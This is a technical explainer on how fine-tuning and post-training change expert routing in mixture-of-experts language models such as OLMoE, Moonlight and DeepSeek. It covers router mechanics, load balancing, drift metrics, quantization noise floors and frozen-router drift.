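# How fine-tuning and post-training change expert routing in mixture-of-experts language models

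## How a mixture-of-experts model assigns tokens to experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that uses only a fraction of its parameters to process each token (a word or fragment of a word). It is a variant of the transformer, a stack of layers that predicts the next token in a sequence. Each layer of an ordinary "dense" transformer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router, a small learned layer that scores every expert for each token to select the few that will process it.

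MoE models save compute because each token uses only some of the parameters. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion per token. In the paper's controlled comparison, an MoE model matched a dense model with the same number of active parameters after about a third of the training tokens. Much larger models now use the same approach. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that activates 49 billion per token.

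Pretraining, the first phase, trains a model to predict the next token on trillions of tokens and produces a base model. Developers rarely release only the base model. They also post-train it to follow instructions and to prefer some answers over others, and outside groups then adapt it to their own languages and subjects. Any of this later training can change which experts each token goes to.

### One token through one layer

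OLMoE is a convenient example because its developers released the weights, the training data and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). It has 16 layers, each with its own router and its own set of 64 experts, so expert 27 in one layer is unrelated to expert 27 in the next.

A token arrives at the layer as a hidden state, a list of 2,048 numbers that encodes what the model has so far computed about that token in its context. The router multiplies this list by a learned matrix and gets 64 raw scores, the router logits, one per expert. A softmax function turns the logits into 64 positive numbers that sum to one. The layer then keeps the eight highest and ignores the rest, which is top-k routing with k = 8. Each of the eight chosen experts processes the same hidden state, and the layer multiplies each expert's output by that expert's softmax probability and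 adds up the results:

$$\text{MoE}(x)=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{Top-}k(r(x))}\text{softmax}(r(x))_i\;E_i(x)$$

In this formula, x is the hidden state, r(x) is the vector of router logits, and E_i(x) is the output of expert i. The transformer adds the sum to the hidden state and passes the result to the next layer.

Suppose a toy layer has four experts, k = 2, and logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The softmax gives 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, so the output is 0.61 times the first expert's result plus 0.22 times the second's. (The two weights add up to 0.83, not 1, because the softmax ran over all four experts before two were dropped.) If further training raises the third logit from 0.5 to 1.1, the third expert replaces the second. Raising the fourth logit by 0.6 instead would leave the selection unchanged. Whether a change in the logits changes the routing therefore depends on how close the logits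 were to the cutoff for selection, which makes routing change harder to measure.

The top-eight cutoff also affects training. It is a discrete step with no gradient (the signal used to adjust a model's parameters), so the router learns through the weights it assigns to the experts it selected. An expert that receives no tokens gets no training from the prediction task.

A router that picks eight of 64 experts for each token has about 4.4 billion possible selections per layer. Mixtral, an earlier open model, picks two of eight large experts, which allows 28. Muennighoff and colleagues found that using more, smaller experts improved results for the same compute, though going from 32 experts to 64 added only a percent or two on their benchmarks.

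### Shared experts and other ways of scoring

Many models differ from OLMoE in ways that affect comparisons between their results. Some add a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's scores. It is meant to learn what all text has in common, leaving the routed experts free to specialize. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has one shared expert per layer and 384 routed experts, six of which process each token. Muennighoff and colleagues tested a shared expert but decided against it. They compared a model that selects four of 32 experts with one that selects three of 31 and always runs one more, and the version with the shared expert did slightly worse. They attributed this to lost flexibility, since the number of possible selections per layer falls from 35,960 to 4,495. Fine-tuning can change a shared expert's weights but not which tokens it processes.

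Models also use different scoring functions. With softmax, raising one expert's logit lowers every other expert's probability. A sigmoid maps each logit to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. DeepSeek-V3 uses a sigmoid, and *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) describes a compact sigmoid-scored layer that rescales the selected experts' scores to add up to one. In the toy layer, the sigmoid scores are 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27, and rescaling gives the two selected experts weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Softmax and the sigmoid both preserve the order of the logits, so they select the same experts when given the same logits. However, they weight those experts differently, which affects what the router learns. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* that their sigmoid baseline outperformed their softmax baseline. DeepSeek-V4,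 the successor to DeepSeek-V3, replaced the sigmoid with the square root of softplus, another smooth function.

In the first three MoE layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash function replaces the learned choice of experts. It maps each token's ID to experts, so the same token goes to the same experts in every context. Fine-tuning cannot change these assignments unless someone changes the function.

### Keeping the load even

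Without a countermeasure, routers tend to favour a few experts. This imbalance reinforces itself because the experts that receive tokens are the ones that improve. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model this way, its first layer sent every token to a single expert. A second expert eventually received some of the tokens, while the others took up memory but went unused.

The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty added to the training objective:

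$$\mathcal{L}_{LB}=N_E\sum_{i=1}^{N_E} f_i\,P_i$$

N_E is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens in the batch that went to expert i (its expert load), and P_i is the routing probability allocated to that expert across the batch. The penalty grows when the same experts have both a high load and a high probability. The load is a count and has no gradient, but multiplying it by the probability, which does have one, lets training lower the probabilities of overloaded experts. OLMoE used a weight of 0.01 for the penalty during pretraining.

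The load-balancing penalty pushes the router to use experts equally, even when that doesn't help the model predict text. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that it may keep experts from specializing in particular kinds of data. Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek argue that its gradients interfere with the language objective, so a weak penalty leaves the load uneven and a strong one damages the model.

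Their alternative is a selection bias. Each expert has its own bias, initially zero, which the layer adds to the expert's score only when picking the top k. After every batch, a rule that uses no gradient lowers the bias of each expert that received more tokens than average and raises the bias of each that received fewer, in steps of 0.001. The weight on an expert's output still comes from its original score, so the bias changes which experts the layer selects without directly changing their weights. In the toy layer with sigmoid scores, a bias of 0.15 on the third expert raises its score from 0.62 to 0.77, above the second expert's 0.73. The layer then selects the third expert in second place but still computes its weight from 0.62.

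Wang and colleagues compared the method with a load-balancing loss on models of one and three billion parameters. In the smaller model, the busiest expert received 72% more tokens than an even share with the loss and 4% more with the bias, averaged over layers on held-out text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50.

Some models that balance experts with a selection bias also keep a balancing loss. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, often said to have no balancing loss, keeps a very weak one to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence. DeepSeek-V4 does the same, with a loss weight of 0.0001. The selection bias is separate from a model's ordinary trained weights, so anyone who fine-tunes a model that uses one has to decide whether to keep updating it.

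### How early routing settles

Two papers from 2024 reported that most token-to-expert assignments become fixed early in pretraining. In *OpenMoE*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared checkpoints of their own MoE model and found that particular tokens went to nearly the same experts throughout. This held even after they cut the share of code in the training data from over half to a fifth or less and switched to a different training objective. They infer that once a token usually goes to one expert, sending it to an expert that rarely processes it raises the prediction error, so training restores the usual assignment. However, the published evidence is thin, consisting of plots for two tokens, the fragments "ed" and "an", with no overall percentage.

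Muennighoff and colleagues put a number on the same pattern with a measure they call router saturation. They ran the same text through an intermediate checkpoint and through the final pretrained model, and counted how many of each token's selected experts the two had in common:

$$\text{Saturation}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\left|\mathcal{E}_i^{(t)}\cap\mathcal{E}_i^{(T)}\right|}{k}$$

Overlap is the share of a token's selected experts at a given checkpoint that are also selected at the final checkpoint, averaged over all tokens. On held-out web text, the overlap for OLMoE's top eight experts reached up to about 60% after 5,000 training steps, or about 20 billion tokens. Random routing would give 12.5%. The paper labels this point 1% of pretraining, but 20 billion tokens is nearer 0.4% of OLMoE's 5.1 trillion. At 40% of pretraining, the overlap reached up to about 80%.

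The 60% figure is a maximum, because the layers differ. Routing settled sooner in later layers, and the first layer lagged well behind the rest. At 60%, roughly five of a token's eight experts were already its final ones.

The same pattern appears in *FLAME-MoE* (2025), another openly documented model family, where the overlap rose sharply in the first few thousand steps and most layers had passed 70% by the midpoint of training. However, the single highest-scoring expert was the most stable part of the selection in FLAME-MoE, while in OLMoE it settled more slowly than the full top eight. The scoring function also seems to affect how quickly routing settles. In experiments in *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) with models of 158 and 679 million parameters, routing settled noticeably faster with rescaled sigmoid scores than with softmax.

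A token's expert assignments may stabilize well before the experts' computations do. Even at 100% overlap in selected experts, the router can still change how heavily it weights each one, and the experts' own parameters keep changing. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the individual neurons inside experts by how much they contribute to the output. Those rankings kept shifting between pretraining checkpoints, while the ranking of whole experts stayed comparatively stable.

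### The training that follows

Several kinds of training can come after pretraining, and each could disturb the assignment.

- Continued pretraining carries on next-token prediction with new text, usually from another language or domain.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts and answers, and goes by the name of instruction tuning when the examples are instructions.
- Preference training shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and shifts it towards the better one.
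- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
- On-policy distillation also has the model write its own answers, but trains it to match the probabilities that one or more teacher models assign to them.

OLMoE's developers used two of these: SFT on about 608,000 examples, then preference training on 60,800 more with direct preference optimization (DPO). For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek applied SFT and reinforcement learning to the base model separately for each of several domains, such as mathematics and coding, then used on-policy distillation to merge the resulting models into one. DeepSeek also calls these domain models "experts", but they are whole models, unrelated to the experts inside a layer. At any stage, a team can train the router along with the rest of the model or freeze it.

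### Why anyone describes an expert

Models with billions of parameters are hard to inspect, but researchers can record exactly which tokens a router sends to each expert. These records often suggest that experts specialize. In layer 7 of OLMoE, Muennighoff and colleagues found one expert that received words for family members ("brother", "daughter", "husband"), another that received religious terms, and another that received days of the week and words for sporting events. They also compared whole domains and found that one expert in the first layer received nearly all tokens from scientific papers on arXiv, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

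If such labels identify a group of experts that handles a language, a team might adapt the model by training only that group. Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*. After continuing to pretrain OLMoE's base model on seven languages, they identified the experts in the last two layers that favoured each language. They then trained those experts, plus a few used heavily across all languages, on related languages with less data, updating under 2% of the model's parameters.

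Labeling an expert by domain can mislead even on the checkpoint used to derive the label. In OpenMoE, expert 21 received more code and mathematics than most experts, but the tokens it received most included the equals sign, the line break and the word "and", which are frequent in both domains. Xue and colleagues concluded that their router assigned tokens largely by identity and that context had little effect. The labels "handles code" and "handles equals signs" both fit the routing data, but they predict different routing on other text. Zhou and colleagues consider the nature of expert specialization still disputed. Their neuron-level evidence suggests that each expert serves several domains but receives more tokens from some than from others.

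Expert labels may also stop being accurate when the checkpoint changes. Muennighoff and colleagues derived their labels for layer 7 from the base OLMoE model, but people use the version that has been through SFT and preference training. The description "this expert handles family words" means both that the router sends such words to the expert and that the expert does something particular with them. Post-training can make the first part false by changing where the router sends tokens (routing drift), or the second by changing the expert's own weights (expert drift). Whether the labels still hold depends on how often each kind of drift occurs and how large it is.

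## How routing change is measured

To measure routing drift, researchers run the same text through the base model and the trained model and record which experts each router selects for each token. They can then compare how many tokens each expert receives, which experts each token goes to, and which experts tend to be selected together. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used all three comparisons in *Router Prior Bias*, and the definitions below mostly follow theirs.

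None of these comparisons measures expert drift directly. Doing so requires a measure of what the experts contribute to the output, such as the neuron rankings of Zhou and colleagues.

### Expert load

The simplest comparison uses the expert loads. In a layer with top-k routing the loads add up to k, since each token goes to k experts. Dividing each load by k gives a distribution that adds up to one. If p is this distribution in the base model and q is the one after training, the total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

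$$\text{TVD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N_E}\left|p_i-q_i\right|$$

If one expert's share of the load falls from 10% to 4% and another's rises by the same six points, the total variation distance (TVD) is 0.06. TVD is 0 when no expert's share has changed and 1 when the two models use entirely different experts.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

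$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) runs from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69. A fall in an expert's share of routing from 22% to 20% adds as much to total variation distance (TVD) as a fall from 2% to zero, but the second adds much more to JSD because the expert drops out of use.

Both are computed from totals, so they miss any exchange of tokens that leaves the totals unchanged.

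### Top-k overlap

Top-k overlap compares the experts that the base model and the trained model select for each token. It uses the same formula as router saturation, which Muennighoff and colleagues used to compare pretraining checkpoints, but averages over layers as well as tokens.

In a layer with four experts and k = 2, the base model might send tokens A and B to experts 1 and 2, and tokens C and D to experts 3 and 4. If training swaps these assignments, A and B go to experts 3 and 4, and C and D go to experts 1 and 2. Every expert still receives two of the four tokens, so the TVD and JSD are both zero. The overlap is also zero, because no token has kept either of its experts.

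Expert loads can change only if some tokens change experts, so the total variation distance (TVD) between the loads before and after training can never exceed one minus the overlap when both are computed from the same selections.

An overlap also has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. With even loads this is k/N_E, or 12.5% for OLMoE. Uneven loads raise that figure because unrelated tokens often go to the same popular experts. If f_i and f′_i are expert i's loads before and after training, the chance level is:

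$$\text{Overlap}_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{N_E} f_i\,f'_i$$

### Co-activation communities

The third comparison looks for groups of experts that the router tends to select together. Lee and colleagues built a graph for each layer, with one node per expert. The weight of the edge between two experts is the share of the N tokens for which S_t, the set of experts selected for token t, includes both:

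$$w_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{i,j\in S_t\},\qquad i\neq j$$

They kept the heaviest 10% of edges and divided the experts into groups with the Louvain method, a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks. Louvain starts with each expert in its own group, then moves experts and merges groups as long as this raises a score called modularity. Modularity is high when the edges inside groups carry more weight than they would if each expert kept its total edge weight but were paired with random partners.

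This gives one partition of the experts for the base model and another for the trained model. Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how well they agree:

$$\text{NMI}(X,Y)=\frac{2\,I(X;Y)}{H(X)+H(Y)},\qquad I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\ln\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

P(x,y) is the share of experts that were in group x before training and group y after it. The mutual information I measures how much knowing an expert's old group narrows down its new one, and the entropies H measure how uncertain the old and new groups are when each is considered separately. Normalized mutual information (NMI) is 1 when the two partitions are identical, even if their groups have different labels, and 0 when they are statistically independent. Lee and colleagues averaged the NMI over layers.

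In the toy layer, experts 1 and 2 form one community and experts 3 and 4 the other. The exchange of tokens leaves those communities intact, so the NMI is 1 although the overlap is 0. If training had instead sent A and B to experts 1 and 3, and C and D to experts 2 and 4, each token would have kept one of its two experts, but the NMI would be 0 because the old communities would give no information about the new ones.

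| Routing after training | TVD | Top-k overlap | Community NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B → 3, 4 and C, D → 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B → 1, 3 and C, D → 2, 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A high community NMI is no evidence that a label such as "this expert handles family words" still holds, because the words could all have moved to another group.

The weight of an edge between two experts also depends on whether it is adjusted for load. Muennighoff and colleagues adjusted for one expert's load by dividing the number of tokens the two experts share by the number sent to that expert. Lee and colleagues made no such adjustment, so two experts can have a heavy edge simply because each receives many tokens.

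### A fine-tuned model measured three ways

Lee and colleagues applied these measures to Moonlight-16B-A3B, an open model with 16 billion parameters whose routers select six of 64 experts per token, alongside two shared experts. They fine-tuned the base model for five epochs on 20,000 maths questions with answers. They used plain SFT, with no load-balancing loss and nothing to hold the router near its starting point. They then compared the routing on about 5,000 tokens of held-out maths text.

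Over three training runs, the top-k overlap with the base model averaged 0.469, so a token kept about 2.8 of its six experts on average. The total variation distance between the loads was 0.320, the Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.093, and the community normalized mutual information (NMI) was 0.575. The runs were consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for the overlap and 0.004 for the NMI.

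An overlap of 0.469 means that 53% of the selections changed. If the TVD counts the same selections, about three-fifths of those changes shifted load from some experts to others and the rest cancelled out. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned Moonlight with a load-balancing loss and with two methods that keep routing close to the base model's. On maths, all four versions had a TVD between 0.306 and 0.320, so it would be hard to tell from load alone how each was trained. Their overlaps ranged more widely, from 0.420 to 0.485.

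Moonlight's expert loads are far from even, which raises the overlap expected by chance. With even loads, that overlap would be 6/64, or 0.094. Lee and colleagues found, using an entropy-based measure, that the base model's selections on answer text were as concentrated as if it used about a quarter of its experts equally. Two random draws of six from the same 16 experts would overlap by 0.375 on average. This estimate is rough, and the shift in loads during training would lower it, but it suggests that 0.469 is much closer to chance than a comparison with 0.094 implies.

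The NMI also needs a baseline. Lee and colleagues generated random graphs that kept each expert's total activity but removed any tendency for particular experts to appear together. For plain SFT on maths, the real graph's NMI was 0.575, only 0.053 higher than that of the random graphs. Most of that score could come from experts keeping similar activity levels, with little from the same experts continuing to appear together.

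### A noise floor from quantization

Routing can change without training. For example, quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, and the resulting small rounding errors alter routing. The size of that change is a useful noise floor for judging the change after fine-tuning.

In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how quantization changed OLMoE's routing on 100 exam-style prompts. Of the eight selected experts, an average of 0.53 experts changed when the model was quantized to 4 bits (an overlap of about 0.93) and 0.22 when it was quantized to 8 bits (about 0.97). Repeated runs at the same precision gave identical routing, so random variation between runs did not cause the changes. Nearly all the changes were at the eighth and ninth ranks, on either side of the selection cutoff.

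They then tested whether these changes made predictions worse. They recorded the experts selected by the 4-bit model and forced the full-precision model to use them, without changing its weights. The average prediction error rose from 2.2767 to 2.2790, while the 4-bit model's own error was 2.3633. The changed selections therefore accounted for only 2.7% of the 4-bit model's increase in error. As a check, they forced the full-precision model to follow its own recorded selections, and the error did not change. Their explanation for the small effect is that experts near the cutoff do almost the same job for a given token, so replacing the eighth-best with the ninth-best has little effect on the error.

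Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *EAC-MoE*, when they imposed the routing of 3-bit models on their full-precision versions. Perplexity rose from 3.84 to 4.17 in Mixtral and from 6.51 to 6.76 in DeepSeek-MoE-16B. On a logarithmic scale, for a fair comparison with the 2.7%, this was about 40% of the 3-bit models' total deterioration. However, their test used coarser quantization and imposed the router's scores as well as its selections, so the weights given to the experts' outputs changed too. Mixtral also selects only two of eight large experts, which leaves less room for harmless substitutions.

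The results of a third experiment fall between those of the other two. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) restored the original router logits in compressed versions of OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that selects eight of 128 experts. At 4 bits, routing accounted for 7–15% of the cases in which compression changed the model's decision. At 8 bits, it accounted for 48–66%, though some of that may come from exact ties between experts at the precision the router uses. Small routing changes can therefore affect decisions, but the 0.53 for OLMoE is good evidence that overlap can fall slightly without the model learning to route differently.

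Plain SFT moved Moonlight's routing well beyond this range. Sakthivel and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which like Moonlight selects six of 64 experts, and found that 4-bit quantization changed 0.47 of the six. Plain SFT changed about 3.2 of Moonlight's six, nearly seven times as many, although the models and texts differ. SFT must often have replaced experts ranked well above sixth.

Sakthivel and colleagues also warn about comparing models with different values of k. Many papers report the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of experts common to both selections divided by the number of distinct experts across the two. One replaced expert gives a distance of 0.222 when k is 8 but 0.286 when k is 6. When quantized to 4 bits, DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a higher Jaccard distance than OLMoE (0.130 against 0.114) even though fewer of its experts changed per token. Sakthivel and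 colleagues recommend comparing the number of replaced experts instead.

### Reading overlap with margins and weights

Top-k overlap counts every replaced expert equally, whether that expert barely made the selection or contributed most to the output.

The router margin, the gap between the last selected logit and the first rejected one, helps to distinguish small shifts in the router's scores from large ones. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* reports median margins between 0.047 and 0.078 in instruction-tuned OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B models, with 62% to 79% of decisions below 0.1. With softmax, a margin of 0.05 means that the last selected expert's probability is only about 5% higher than that of the first rejected one. A tiny shift in the logits can therefore lower the overlap for many tokens. If the tokens that changed experts had wide margins in the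 base model, the router's scores must have moved much further.

For a model with a selection bias, such as Moonlight, the margin has to include the bias.

Comparing the routing weights is another check, because the selected experts can change even when the router's probabilities move only slightly. In the four-expert layer of the previous section, raising the third logit from 0.5 to 1.1 replaced the second expert with the third, so the overlap for that token is 0.5. The first expert stays in place with more than half the probability, and the total variation distance (TVD) between the router's probabilities before and after is only 0.09.

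Overlap can also understate a change. In *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMoE on the same instructions in two ways. One version always used eight experts per token during training, and the other used a random number between six and ten. When both ran with eight experts, their selections differed by only 7.08%, but the highest-scoring expert differed for 13.62% of tokens. Chai and colleagues also calculated the JSD between the routers' probabilities for each token, which reflects changes in weight that overlap leaves out.

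### Where community measures break down

The NMI depends on how the graph is built. For Moonlight after plain SFT on maths, Lee and colleagues obtained 0.729 when they kept the heaviest 5% of edges, 0.580 with 10%, and 0.410 with 20%, all from the same checkpoint. The ranking of their training methods stayed the same, so the measure can still be used to compare models analysed in the same way. Replacing Louvain with the related Leiden algorithm changed the scores by no more than 0.009.

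NMI also has a known bias. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) shows that random partitions of a finite set score above zero on average and that partitions with too many groups score too high. Suppose the base model's 64 experts form eight groups of eight, and after training the algorithm puts every expert in its own group. The new partition can't be used to recover the old groups, yet the NMI is 0.67. Something similar could happen in sparse expert graphs, because keeping a tenth of the edges leaves at most about 200 of the 2,016 possible pairs connected, and any expert that loses all its edges becomes a separate group.

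A high NMI can be misleading. In one control run, Lee and colleagues shuffled experts across communities and forced tokens to follow the shuffled assignment during training. That model had the highest NMI of the four they compared, which they attribute to NMI's limited resolution on weakly clustered graphs.

Jerdee and colleagues propose correcting the mutual information for the number of bits needed to describe the groups, then dividing the result by the entropy of the reference partition alone. For routing drift, the base model's partition is the natural reference.

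No correction helps if the base model has little community structure. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has the same number of routed experts and the same k as Moonlight, but its loads are much more even. Lee and colleagues measured the distance between each base model's loads and a uniform distribution by summing the absolute differences, without the factor of one half used in the TVD. On the maths data, this distance was 0.14 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.54 for Moonlight. They averaged the loads over layers first, which probably hides some imbalance, because experts with the same index in different layers are unrelated.

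When the edges of a graph have nearly equal weights, small fluctuations can decide which experts are grouped into the same community. After fine-tuning DeepSeek-V2-Lite on maths in four different ways, Lee and colleagues got NMI scores between 0.487 and 0.503, too close to distinguish the methods. The model had hardly any communities to begin with, so a score near 0.49 does not show that training destroyed half of them. It is unclear why the two models differ. Moonlight scores experts with a sigmoid and balances them with a selection bias, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses softmax, but no experiment has isolated the effect of that choice on these two models.

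OLMoE may also be poorly suited to co-activation analysis, because Muennighoff and colleagues found little strong co-activation within its layers, apart from a few groups of two or three experts. In layer 7, two experts that both received connecting words such as "Then" and "Therefore" had a co-activation of 60%.

### Why the text must stay the same

Routing depends on the text as well as the model, so a difference can be attributed to training only if both models are tested on the same text. In the Moonlight base model, Lee and colleagues found that the loads on maths and on code differed by a summed distance of 0.37, or a TVD of about 0.19. That is more than half the 0.320 they measured after fine-tuning. Someone who tested the base model on code and the fine-tuned model on maths would therefore find a large routing change even if fine-tuning had not affected routing.

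The balance between questions and answers in the test set also affects the measurement. Lee and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the base model's expert use on maths and code. The similarity is 1 when the model uses its experts in identical proportions for both. It was 0.44 for the questions and 0.79 for the answers, so a test set with longer answers would make the two domains look more alike.

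The chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer, also affects routing. The markers are tokens with their own expert assignments, and through attention they affect the hidden states of the tokens that follow. If the base model gets plain text and the released model gets the same words in a template, the measured drift includes the effect of the template. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by using the template for both models or for neither. Plain text matches the conditions under which most expert labels were made, while the template matches how people use the released model. However, using the template means the base model has to process markers it may seldom have encountered in pretraining.

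The sample must also be large enough for the measure. With 5,000 tokens and six experts per token, each of Moonlight's 64 experts in a layer receives about 470 tokens on average, but each pair is chosen together only about 37 times. Community measures are therefore noisier than load measures on the same text. Tokens from one prompt tend to resemble each other, so Sakthivel and colleagues calculated their error margins by resampling whole prompts instead of individual tokens.

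Both models have to process the same answers rather than generate their own. Otherwise their texts diverge after a few words, and there are no matching tokens to compare. This method isolates the change in routing on identical text, but it misses an indirect effect that occurs in use, where post-training changes the words the model generates and those words affect which experts it uses.

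## Why routing changes even when the router is frozen

Many teams freeze the router during fine-tuning to protect the routing learned in pretraining. Freezing keeps the rule that turns a hidden state into expert scores constant, but the hidden states can still change because the earlier layers and the attention step in the router's own layer can keep training. The same text can therefore produce a different hidden state at the router and go to different experts.

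### What changes a router logit

The router logit of an expert is the dot product w·h, where w is that expert's row of the router's matrix and h is the hidden state. If training changes the row by Δw and the hidden state by Δh, the new logit minus the old one is

$$(w+\Delta w)\cdot(h+\Delta h)-w\cdot h=\Delta w\cdot h+w\cdot\Delta h+\Delta w\cdot\Delta h$$

The term Δw·h is the effect of changing only the row, and w·Δh is the effect of changing only the hidden state. The product Δw·Δh appears only when both have changed.

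Selection depends on differences between logits. A selected expert i leads an unselected expert j by (w_i − w_j)·h, and j overtakes i when training reduces that lead by more than its original size. The selection changes exactly when this happens for at least one such pair. With a frozen router every Δw is zero, so the change in the lead is

$$(w_i-w_j)\cdot\Delta h$$

The toy layer from before has four experts, k = 2 and logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. A hidden state of (1, 1) gives those logits if the router's rows are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (−1, 0). If fine-tuning then moves the hidden state to (0.5, 1.5) while the router stays frozen, the logits become 2.0, 0.5, 0.75 and −0.5, and the third expert replaces the second. The second expert had led the third by 0.5, and the change in the hidden state reduced that lead by 0.75.

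If training had also changed the third expert's row from (0, 0.5) to (0, 0.7), its logit would have risen by 0.55 instead of 0.25. Of that rise, 0.2 comes from Δw·h, 0.25 from w·Δh and 0.1 from Δw·Δh. Freezing the router removes the two terms that contain Δw but leaves the 0.25 from w·Δh, which was enough to change the selection.

Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that the selected experts stay the same if every logit changes by less than half the router margin. Even if the last selected expert's logit falls by almost that much and the first rejected expert's rises by almost that much, the selected expert still ranks higher. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) gives the same proof and adds that a cap on how many tokens an expert may accept can still change which experts run. *ReMoE*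 (2026) proves the equivalent result for routing probabilities.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the toy layer, a smaller move to (0.7, 1.3) changes the second expert's logit by 0.3, which is more than half of the 0.5 margin, but the second expert still ranks above the third, 0.70 to 0.65. In real models, the guarantee covers only small logit changes. For instruction-tuned OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the reported median margins of 0.047 to 0.078 protect a typical token only against changes below about 0.02 to 0.04.

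However, many changes in the hidden state have no effect on which experts are selected. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves their order unchanged, so a change can alter the selection only if it affects some logits differently from others. Labzin and colleagues isolate these changes by subtracting the average row from every row of the router's matrix. For an instruction-tuned OLMoE with 64 experts, the resulting matrix has rank 63. The hidden state has 2,048 numbers, so it can change in 1,985 independent directions without affecting the selection in that layer.

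Those directions differ between layers. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) splits each hidden state into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that does not. The part that affects the scores changes substantially from layer to layer, while the other stays fairly stable, with a similarity of 0.75 to 0.90. A shift that doesn't change which experts one layer selects could therefore persist and change which experts a later layer selects.

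### How an early change reaches later layers

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the hidden state it received, so a change in one layer's output carries forward to every later router. Attention comes before the router within a layer, so training the attention in layer 5 changes the input to that layer's router and to all later ones. The experts come after the router, so training the experts in layer 5 changes router inputs only from layer 6 onwards.

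If a team trains only the experts, the first router in the network will get the same inputs as before and select the same experts.

A changed selection in one layer also alters that layer's output, which further shifts the inputs to later routers. This could in principle amplify a small change, but the effect of a single replacement may be modest. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, studied models made by combining the weights of several fine-tuned specialists without further training. They fed the same hidden state to the same set of experts, once with the specialist's selection and routing weights and once with the merged model's. Where the selections differed, the cosine similarity between the two combined outputs averaged 0.896 to 0.976, depending on the model and merging method.

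Some of that similarity comes from experts present in both selections, so Wang, Gu and colleagues also built random selections with the same overlap and routing weights. The real selections were still more similar than the random ones, by 0.112 to 0.147. But the individual experts that had entered and left were hardly alike, with an average cosine of only 0.041 to 0.096 even for the most similar pair for each token. This fits poorly with Sakthivel and colleagues' suggestion that experts near the cutoff do almost the same job. It seems more likely that the weighted sum is robust to replacing some of its members. But cosine similarity doesn't measure the size of an output, and Wang, Gu and colleagues took these measurements only in the last five MoE layers.

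### Separating the inputs from the router

In the same study, Wang, Gu and colleagues tested the decomposition directly. They ran identical text through a specialist and the merged model, saved the hidden states that reached each router, and computed which experts would be selected under all four combinations of old or new router with old or new input. Using the old router with the new input isolates w·Δh, while using the new router with the old input isolates Δw·h.

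They used 256 prompts covering mathematics, instruction following, science and code, and counted a selection as changed if at least one expert differed. They merged each model in two ways, by averaging the specialists' weights and by "task arithmetic", which adds scaled differences between the specialists and the base model.

| Model and merging method | Selections changed | Of these, changed by the new input alone | Changed by the new router alone |
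|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE, average | 33.9% | 77.7% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeekMoE, task arithmetic | 46.7% | 78.5% | 1.14% |
| OLMoE, average | 42.7% | 85.8% | 0.62% |
| OLMoE, task arithmetic | 54.3% | 87.0% | 0.36% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average | 26.5% | 96.9% | 0.03% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, task arithmetic | 33.2% | 96.9% | 0.04% |

In the remaining cases, either change was enough by itself or neither was. Replacing only the router almost never altered a selection that replacing only the input would have left unchanged. Across OLMoE's 16 layers, selections differed more where the hidden states had moved further (correlation 0.73), although both vary with depth, possibly for other reasons.

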